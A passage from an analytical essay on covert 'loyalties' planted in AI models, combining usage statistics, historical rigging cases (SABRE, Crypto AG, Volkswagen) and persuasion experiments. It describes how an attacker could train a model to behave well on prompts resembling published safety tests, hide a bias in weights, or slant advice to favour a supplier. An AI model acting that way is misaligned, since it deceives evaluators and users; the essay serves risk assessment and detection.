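The first term of the formula has grown quickly in software. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post on a survey of 7,258 web developers, reports that AI wrote about 56 per cent of their code on average in 2026, up from 28 per cent in 2025. These are the developers' own estimates, and people who answer a survey about AI may use it more than others do. But if the figures are roughly right, the harm from an unchanged bias in coding models would have doubled in a year because people used the models more.

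Use of AI agents is growing too. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59 per cent of whom used agents at work in April 2026, compared with 31 per cent the year before. Among respondents who worked in government, 35 per cent used them daily. The rate among civil servants in general may be well below that, because the respondents were people who answer a programming website's survey.

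The clearest official usage numbers come from the American military. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that more than 1.6 million personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first six months (CDAO, 2026). They had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. That is an average of roughly a dozen to sixty prompts per person, so many of them can't have been relying on it every day.

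By September the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Until then it offered only a version of Google's Gemini. Most of the work is routine and unclassified, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. One use the Pentagon suggested for Grok was market research for staff who buy equipment, which is close to what the invented purchasing assistant does.

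Comparable counts are hard to find for hiring. Kim and colleagues mention that employers already use software that gives each CV a single score, but their simulation does not measure how many real applications language models screen.

Exposure to any one bias also depends on how concentrated the market is. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports, based on spending by businesses that use Ramp's expense platform, that 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8 per cent paid OpenAI. Only a small minority used open-source models. These percentages don't measure how much each business used the models, and they overlap because some businesses paid both companies.

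Surveys by investors show that a few companies dominate, but the surveys differ on which one leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32 per cent of large organisations' use, ahead of OpenAI with 25 and Google with 20. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and put OpenAI first. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78 per cent of these companies used OpenAI's models in production and that about 56 per cent of their spending on models went to OpenAI. Each AI company sells several models, so its share overstates how much use would be exposed to a loyalty in just one of them.

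### What shrinks the harm

Several things reduce the total, and because their effects multiply, a few modest reductions can make it much smaller. The table applies invented reductions to the 70 extra flawed components.

| Change to the example | Extra flawed components |
|---|---|
| No change | 70 |
| Reviewers catch half of the flaws | 35 |
| Competing models without the bias write 60 per cent of the code | 28 |
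| Developers discard a fifth of what the model writes | 56 |
| All three of these changes together | 11 |
| Only the target group is a tenth of the size | 7 |

Human review is common, though not universal. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63 per cent of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60 per cent blocked them from changing systems without approval. But a reviewer can approve a change without noticing a subtle flaw in it. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96 per cent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Reviewing advice is harder still, because a recommendation for a reputable supplier contains no error to find.

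Developers can also ask a second model to do the checking, but Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company. The judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, and a judge might do better on code, but a reviewer from another company is clearly the safer choice. A reviewer with the same planted bias as the author model could miss close to 100 per cent of the flaws that bias causes.

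Competition reduces the number of decisions that pass through a biased model. It would help more if customers compared different models' answers, which more of them can now do. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. However, one explanation Kharazian offers is that engineers prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case nobody puts the same question to both.

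Users may also ignore what a model tells them. The Decoder reports that in 2025, 46 per cent of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI tools and only 3 per cent trusted it highly, although nearly half used such tools every day. Spiro tested whether language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, by following 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their general movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it does not rule out real influence. The forecasters were also skilled and considerably more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement, perhaps more than a junior official comparing office computers would have.

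Targeting a smaller group reduces the total harm but not the risk to each member. In the worked example, shrinking the group to a tenth of its size cuts the extra flawed components to seven, but each member still faces a flaw rate of 27 per cent instead of 20. A smaller group also gives testers fewer cases to compare.

### Known terms and guesses

Only the number of decisions has much public data behind it, and most of that data is user counts and users' own estimates. Outsiders have to guess what share of the decisions concerns a given target, though an AI company could work it out from its own records if it thought to look for that target.

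Testers can measure the rise in bad outcomes for a given model and topic, as they have done for code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and persuasion experiments can provide a similar measurement for advice. A result for one model is a poor guide to the size of a loyalty planted in another, because the attacker chooses that size. The share of bad outcomes that review misses is also largely a guess, because surveys record how often people say they check, while the formula requires how often they catch the problem. For infrastructure, the severity of each harm is the least certain term, since one flaw in thousands may cause nearly all of the damage.

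Multiplying the terms also multiplies their uncertainties. If the estimates for three terms could each be too high or too low by a factor of three, the worked example's 70 extra flawed components could be anywhere from about 3 to 1,890. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing situations, such as the same bias before and after a company doubles its use of AI, than for predicting a total.

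It also assumes that the bias exists. To estimate present risk, one would have to multiply the result by the probability that somebody has planted such a loyalty in a widely used model, and public evidence gives little basis for estimating that probability.

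## Rigged systems before language models: SABRE, Crypto AG and Volkswagen

There is little public evidence on how often people plant loyalties in language models, but companies and governments have secretly rigged simpler systems. SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, favoured the airline's own flights. Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by American and West German intelligence, sold governments cipher machines that those agencies could break. Volkswagen's engine software kept pollution low during official tests and let it rise on the road. All three systems followed fixed rules without understanding whom they benefited, so they are useful precedents for crude loyalties in AI models.

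### SABRE's order of flights

In the mid-1970s, American Airlines and United Airlines each decided to put their own computer reservation systems in travel agencies. An agent entered a route and a date, and the screen listed flights from many airlines. American's system, SABRE, became the largest. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that such systems displayed their owners' flights first until federal rules came in.

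Programmers could bias a screen just by changing the order of the flights, even if every flight and fare was listed correctly. The agent was free to read the whole list, but an agent with a customer waiting had good reason to book the first suitable flight, and the customer usually couldn't see the screen.

People in the industry knew about the bias. American's president told Congress in 1983 that the competitive reason for building the system was to display American's flights favourably. Rival airlines could look up a route they flew and see where their own flights appeared. The people who didn't know were mostly travellers, who had no reason to think that their agent's computer favoured one airline. SABRE is therefore a borderline case of a covert loyalty.

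According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, first imposed rules on booking systems in November 1984. Some bias remained, and in March 1985 *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems* (Dole, 1985) announced that United, American and TWA intended to remove deliberate bias from their main displays. Together the three airlines had more than 80 per cent of the market.

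A year later, Delta accused American of bringing the bias back through what it called an "elapsed time scheme". This accusation is harder to prove, because passengers do prefer shorter journeys, so American could have had an innocent reason to rank flights by journey time. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Delta's estimate that if the scheme diverted one $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals, American would take $120 million a year from its competitors. If each terminal handled 200 bookings a month (an invented figure), that would be a shift of only half a percentage point. Delta's estimate was a competitor's hypothetical example, not a measurement. It also covers only lost sales, and leaves out any harm to travellers who took a worse flight.

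The problem never fully went away. In the Federal Register (1997), the US government was still explaining how it could act against ranking abuses that its rules did not cover. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* reports that the legal ban on biased displays has since lapsed. American, which by then no longer owned Sabre, sued it for bias.

### Crypto AG's weakened ciphers

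Governments use cipher machines to scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Crypto AG, which the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin founded in Switzerland, was one of the world's leading makers of these machines. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich about the company in 1970. According to Crypto Museum, each agency held half of the shares from June 1970, and the CIA held all of them from June 1994.

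Ownership gave the agencies control of the ciphers. The Washington Post, drawing on a classified CIA history of the operation, reported that the agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes. A rigged machine still scrambled messages, and the intended recipient could still unscramble them, so it seemed to the buyer to work. Only an eavesdropper who knew about the weakness could use it to read messages without the key. The machine needed no trigger, because the same flaw affected every message it encrypted.

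Daily Sabah (2020) reports that Crypto AG supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, and that in the 1980s its machines provided roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed. SPYSCAPE's *The Spy Heist of the Century*, citing Crypto Museum, reports that the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80 to 90 per cent of the country's traffic. The effect is hard to measure in money or lives. The customers paid for machines that exposed their secrets, but the CIA and BND would count that as a benefit, as would some of their allies.

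The operation was nearly exposed in 1992, when Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on espionage charges. After his release he claimed that the machines contained a back door, and the company fired him. According to Coffee or Die's *Operation Rubicon*, the BND then withdrew, but the CIA ran the company until selling it in 2018. Conclusive public evidence came only in February 2020, when The Washington Post and two broadcasters, ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland, published what they had learned from the CIA's own history. The operation had by then ended, after running for almost half a century.

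### Volkswagen's two modes

Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public so that anyone can repeat the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that used the pattern to detect when a car was being tested.

Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When the designers realised that the engine could not both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, they gave its software two modes. The car met the limits in test mode, but in road mode the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides allowed by the US standard.

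Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the rule from the engine software and leaked technical documents in *How They Did It*. The rule appears in the documents as the "acoustic condition", a name that suggested engine noise. When the engine started, the software checked temperatures and air pressure against limits so wide that almost any journey qualified, and put the car in test mode. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed, using up to seven stored pairs of curves. Each pair marked the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. Suppose that, after five minutes, every known test would have taken the car between one and four kilometres. A car that had gone six kilometres could not be in any of them, so the software switched to road mode.

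This rule did not have to be very accurate. If it kept a car in test mode on an ordinary journey, the car polluted less than Volkswagen had planned, and nobody complained. Volkswagen risked exposure only if the rule made the opposite mistake and let the car pollute during a test.

The engineers also refined the rule. The stored curves first appeared in 2007, and by 2009 the number of pairs had grown from five to seven. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that test mode was straining the exhaust system. Cars had been starting in test mode, so in 2014 the engineers made them start in road mode and switch if the software detected a test. They also added a check on whether the steering wheel was being turned, since a driver has little reason to turn it during a test on rollers. The Justice Department says that Volkswagen delivered these changes to existing customers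 in an update that it said would improve durability and emissions.

The software was in about 590,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016) puts the worldwide total at an estimated 11 million, mostly in Europe.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between the two modes without knowing the cars had them. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they put portable equipment on three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and measured the exhaust on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the standard's limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). For more than 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen gave regulators data meant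 to suggest innocent technical faults. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company in September 2015, and it later pleaded guilty to three felonies.

### How many people the pollution killed

Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles, which raise the risk of death from heart disease. Chossière, Malina and colleagues (2017) estimated the health effects of excess emissions from the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany*. They calculated from road tests that these cars emitted an average of 0.85 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, compared with a European limit of 0.18. From 2008 to 2015, the cars emitted about 240,000 tonnes more than the limit allowed. The researchers used a model of atmospheric chemistry to follow the pollution across Europe, and published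 health studies to estimate how many deaths the exposure caused.

Their central estimate is 1,200 early deaths, about one for every 2,200 cars. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 130 to 2,800, because the cars' typical emissions and the effect of the particles were uncertain. They left out the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, on which health studies disagree. Including them would roughly double the total.

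Other peer-reviewed studies estimated early deaths in the United States and across Europe. Chossière and colleagues cite three earlier studies that put the American total at between 46 and 59. The United States had fewer of the cars, and each tonne of pollution does less damage there. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen’s Lack of Compliance*, estimated 5 to 50 deaths for each year that the American cars were in use. For Europe as a whole, an earlier study by Oldenkamp and colleagues used a simpler method and estimated 5,000. At the rate of deaths per tonne that Chossière and colleagues found for German emissions, the same pollution would have caused about 2,500.

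The German estimate counts all pollution above the legal limit, whatever the cause. Other manufacturers' diesel cars also exceeded the limits on the road, though nobody had identified cheating software in them. Volkswagens without the software might have done the same, so it may account for only some of the 1,200 deaths. Even so, a fixed rule in an engine computer probably contributed to hundreds of deaths, and no doctor could have traced any of them to a Volkswagen.

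### Judgement supplied in advance

People did all the difficult thinking in these cases, mostly before the machines reached their users. American's programmers decided which flights to favour, and Crypto AG's owners chose a weakness that customers would miss. Volkswagen's engineers studied the official tests so that the car only had to compare a distance with two numbers.

Volkswagen is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the view that a dangerous covert agent must be clever enough to hide. For years its cars kept emissions low whenever regulators tested them, and behaving well under testing is much of what Banerjee's concealment condition requires of a loyal model. A simple rule was enough because the regulators kept using the same published tests. An attacker could similarly train a model to behave well whenever a prompt resembles a published safety test question, without the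 model having to reason about whether anyone was watching. The trick would fail on a test that the attacker had not foreseen, as Volkswagen's did in tests on the open road.

The case also weakens the objection that crude loyalties cannot adapt. The software could not adapt by itself, but the engineers could change it in cars that customers already owned. AI companies replace and update their models often, so an insider could revise a planted bias in the same way.

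The harm was large because many people relied on these systems and had no reason to check them. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* describes Crypto AG as one of the most reputable firms in its market, and that reputation got its machines into government and military offices. The number of users mattered as much as their trust. SABRE had about 50,000 terminals in 1986, while the Pentagon's AI platform alone now has 1.7 million users.

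In each case, though, the beneficiary owned or made the product it rigged. The cases are therefore good evidence of what a developer might do with its own model, or what a government might do with a developer it secretly controlled, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same by poisoning training data.

Nobody uncovered any of these schemes by checking outputs one at a time. A SABRE screen listed real flights, but rivals found the bias by comparing their flights' positions with American's. The West Virginia engineers compared a Volkswagen's emissions on the road with the limit it met in every official laboratory test. Testers can compare an AI model's answers in a similar way by using matched controls. Crypto AG's customers had nothing to compare, since a message looks the same whether or not a spy has read it, and the full story emerged only through a leak. Biased advice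 from an AI model would resemble SABRE's bias, because comparisons could reveal it. Security flaws that a coding model planted for a foreign intelligence service would be closer to Crypto AG, because users might never see the effects.

### Readable code and unreadable weights

Once people suspected Volkswagen, they could examine its engine software. Felix Domke, whose talk Amara transcribes, extracted the software from a Volkswagen Sharan, found the acoustic function, and confirmed what it did by driving the test cycle and recording data. Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the same pattern in 926 versions of engine software and found potential cheating devices in 406. They point out that it is hard to deny the purpose of code that checks a car's progress against official test cycles.

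A model's weights contain no such clear evidence, because no particular line in them instructs the model to prefer one supplier. An investigator who found a slant might therefore get no further than regulators did in 2014, when they had a measured difference and Volkswagen offered a series of innocent explanations for it. Volkswagen kept up its explanations for 18 months, and an AI company might keep up its own for much longer unless emails, training data or a witness supplied proof of intent.

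This difference is easy to exaggerate, because readable code helps only if someone who can read it is willing to report what it does. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computers, wrote the cheating code and that Volkswagen then enabled it, which would mean that people at a second company could have read it from the start. Independent researchers explained how it worked only after the scandal broke. The software was proprietary, a luxury car can contain 100 million lines of code, and Contag's team depended on documents that car enthusiasts had obtained and traded online. The team's search program found only the kind of device it was designed to find, and they discovered a different kind in the Fiat 500X by hand. That device reduced the cleaning of an exhaust filter for nitrogen oxides 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long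 as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting tests. Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their own offices for decades. Readable code is much more useful for investigating a suspicion than for raising one.

A trained bias is also noisy, unlike an ordinary rule, which gives exact results. A Volkswagen running the same software enters the same mode every time it makes the same journey, so tests on two cars were enough to raise suspicion. A narrow loyalty of the kind that Lamerton and Roger describe only makes some answers more likely, so a single answer cannot prove that the loyalty exists. Even a tester who ran 100 comparisons could not tell the purchasing assistant's five extra recommendations from luck, because chance alone typically moves the count by about five.

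The noise is a problem for the attacker too. Volkswagen's engineers could make sure that nearly all of the software's mistakes were harmless to the company. Someone who trains a bias into a model lacks that control, and the bias may appear in conversations where the attacker doesn't want it or fail to appear where they do. Models are also far easier to test than cars. A tester can ask a chatbot thousands of paired questions in an afternoon, whereas the West Virginia team had to drive its cars for days with measuring equipment in the back.

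### The cases nobody caught

These schemes all came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often such schemes happen or how long they usually last. Those that remain secret may be subtler or better protected, or may have escaped discovery by luck.

Luck helped expose Volkswagen. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia engineers, wrote in his slides that "Serendipity played a major role". The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Volkswagen's American fines and settlements later came to about $20 billion. If the grant had gone to a team that tested three other cars, Volkswagen might have sold its diesels for several more years. Without the leaked history of Crypto AG, the public would still have little more than a dismissed salesman's claims about the company.

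Once the Volkswagen scandal gave researchers a reason to look, Contag and colleagues found the Fiat device, and in later road tests West Virginia University (2017) measured nitrogen oxides at 3 to 20 times the government standards. High emissions do not prove cheating, but the tests show how much the official procedure had missed. An earlier case involved General Motors, which from 1991 to 1995 sold Cadillacs whose software made the fuel mixture richer, and the exhaust dirtier, whenever the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time were run with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine, but regulators went on using predictable tests.

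However, SABRE, Crypto AG and Volkswagen are famous because they were large, and a list of every rigged product, including the failures, would probably show much less damage on average. Large effects are also easier to detect. If Volkswagen's cars had exceeded the emissions limit on the road by 20 per cent, instead of by 5 to 35 times, the engineers who tested them might well have blamed hills and traffic.

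## Experiments on whether slanted AI output changes people's decisions

SABRE's biased screens earned American Airlines money only because travel agents booked from them. Biased AI advice likewise does harm only if people act on it, and the share who do is one of the terms in the harm formula. Researchers can estimate that share by randomly assigning people to a slanted model or to a control group, which uses an unslanted model or none, and comparing what the groups think or decide.

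In many of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as winning support for a policy, and let it choose its own arguments, so they were testing a capable persuader. A crude loyalty can influence people only through fixed habits, such as suggesting one option more often, putting it first or saying less about the alternatives. The case that crude loyalties are dangerous therefore depends on experiments that test such habits.

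### Suggestions while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third, the control group, wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for half of these people and critical of it for the rest. People who received favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction.

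Some of this was convenience, since accepting a suggestion saves typing. But people's views changed too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The shifts in each direction were about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, 10 per cent called its suggestions unbalanced, and 30 per cent did when it disagreed.

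The assistant's effect appeared in people's first sentence and stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that it worked more like a default setting than like an argument. However, Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and 86 per cent of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side. A weaker slant would probably move people less, though it would also be harder to notice.

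Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that 1,485 of them wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the information in the suggestions does not explain the whole effect. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

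The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance and covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Again, people with an assistant moved towards its side and the control group did not. About three-quarters of that first group called the assistant's suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

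These results may not apply to every kind of autocomplete. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studies single-word suggestions, warns that experiments with suggested phrases and paragraphs may overestimate the influence of shorter suggestions, especially where the bias is subtle.

### City budgets and unfamiliar topics

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans act as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and settled on a final version. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and had secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

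Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. All four changes differed significantly from those of people in the same party who used the neutral chatbot.

In a second task, the same people gave opinions on obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. Their opinions mostly moved towards the chatbot's slant. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. A model can therefore shift opinions even without being instructed to, which makes it harder to choose a fair control group.

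Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasive techniques that the three chatbots used to discuss the budget, but the chatbots differed in emphasis. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A fixed bias could produce this difference without any planning. But these chatbots could also answer objections, so the experiment does not show how much emphasis alone would influence people.

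### Order and persuasion in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of a fixed habit from that of active persuasion. In its experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A fifth of the books, picked at random, counted as sponsored, so about 20 per cent of people would have chosen one without any promotion. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

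| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

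(People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.)

People using the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first chose those books more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance, but not significantly more often than people using the search page. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Order may also matter less for a novel, which people choose to suit their own taste, than it did for a travel agent booking a flight for someone else.

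*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw a slanted summary moved towards its stance in their attitudes, intentions and support for policies, compared with people who saw no summary. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

Persuasion had a much larger effect in the bookshop, but there the models chose their own tactics. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. An attacker could train a model to do both routinely. However, because the models chose when to use these tactics, the association does not prove that the tactics caused people's choices. No group used a chatbot that simply undersold the alternatives. That would have been the best test of a crude loyalty.

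### Recommendations without arguments

Other experiments involve no conversation. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women after seeing biased recommendations. The study first gave the recommendations without explanations, then with explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote in ordinary language. The recommendations had about the same effect with or without the explanations.

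In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed. The invented purchasing assistant gained its supplier 800 orders, assuming buyers follow 80 per cent of its advice. At the rate in the faces experiment, it would gain about 330. Buyers who had not yet formed an opinion might follow its advice more often.

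*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested biased advice in a simulated medical diagnosis task, in which people classified images of tissue with help from a fictitious AI system. People followed its recommendations even when they were noticeably wrong, and kept making the same errors when they later did the task without help. The researchers also invented the disease and the images so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Experienced doctors working in their own field might resist bad advice better.

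These three experiments most directly support the case that crude loyalties already pose serious risk, because a system can influence people with slanted output without having a goal or answering their objections. However, the tasks had little at stake, and a manager signing a large contract has more reason to check a recommendation.

### How much persuasion depends on the model

The largest trials tested active persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The researchers also improved a small model of 8 billion parameters by having another model predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive. This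 raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Persuasion therefore doesn't require the most advanced model, but it still usually requires a system that works towards a goal in each reply, which a crude loyalty doesn't do. One part of the 2025 trials is closer to a crude loyalty, because some people read a fixed 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive, which implies that the fixed message moved opinions by about 7 points. An attacker could write such a message in advance, and the model would only have to repeat it.

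*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation does not require clever tactics. In a randomised trial with 233 people, AI agents with a hidden objective moved people's preferences towards harmful options. Agents that were also given established manipulation strategies did no more harm. The simpler agents could still choose what to say, so this is not evidence about fixed habits.

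By 2026, AI models could persuade people better than experts could in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, with neutral chats as a control. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

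That advantage seems to come from the amount of information rather than from subtle manipulation. A loyal model could exploit this advantage if it could choose claims that helped its principal in any discussion. A crude loyalty would be limited to the topics and claims the attacker fixed in advance.

### Noticing the slant, and what warnings do

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about a slant protects people from it. In the budget and opinion tasks, 54 per cent of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found that it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not recognise it. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons.

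In three experiments, warnings did not reliably reduce the AI's influence. Dolan reports that in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, telling people about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote did not reduce its effect. In the bookshop experiment, the share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A label describing this tendency made people trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably change its influence on whether they thought they were in the right.

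Other warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people what percentage of an AI system's medical recommendations were wrong. Emphasising this risk rather than the system's accuracy made people less likely to follow bad suggestions or pick up the system's bias. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's misconceptions were less persuasive when people had first heard that it was biased against their party.

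The successful warnings may have worked because they gave people a specific reason for doubt, such as an error rate or a political opponent. When a loyalty is covert, nobody who could warn users knows whom the model favours. A developer can still say that its chatbot makes mistakes, but people remained susceptible when Williams-Ceci's team tested such a disclaimer, according to Science News.

Fixed habits may be especially hard to notice. In the bookshop experiment, people were much worse at naming the promoted books when the chatbot only listed them first than when it argued for them. An attacker therefore has to give up some influence to lower the risk of discovery. The same was true when the persuasive chatbot hid its intent.

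### How long the influence lasts

Most of these experiments measured only immediate effects. Where researchers contacted people again, the effects had faded considerably. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

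Fading matters much less to the supplier behind the purchasing assistant than to someone who wants to change public opinion, because a buyer may place the order within minutes of reading the advice. In the 2026 study, for example, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity already had the money from the first one.

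People who discover the slant do not necessarily change their decision either. In the bookshop experiment, people could keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who chose to keep theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did, though a dollar gives people little incentive to reconsider.

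### From survey answers to actions

A change of opinion in a survey is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested for both in 14,779 British adults. AI systems tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

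But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Giving people information about the issue changed their attitudes most but increased signing least. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The surveys after the writing experiments are therefore weak evidence of what people would go on to do. The bookshop experiment is better evidence, because people believed they would receive the book they chose.

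All of these experiments were also artificial. Researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, and few voters would willingly give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. This is less of a problem for evidence about crude loyalties, because people go to a purchasing assistant for advice.

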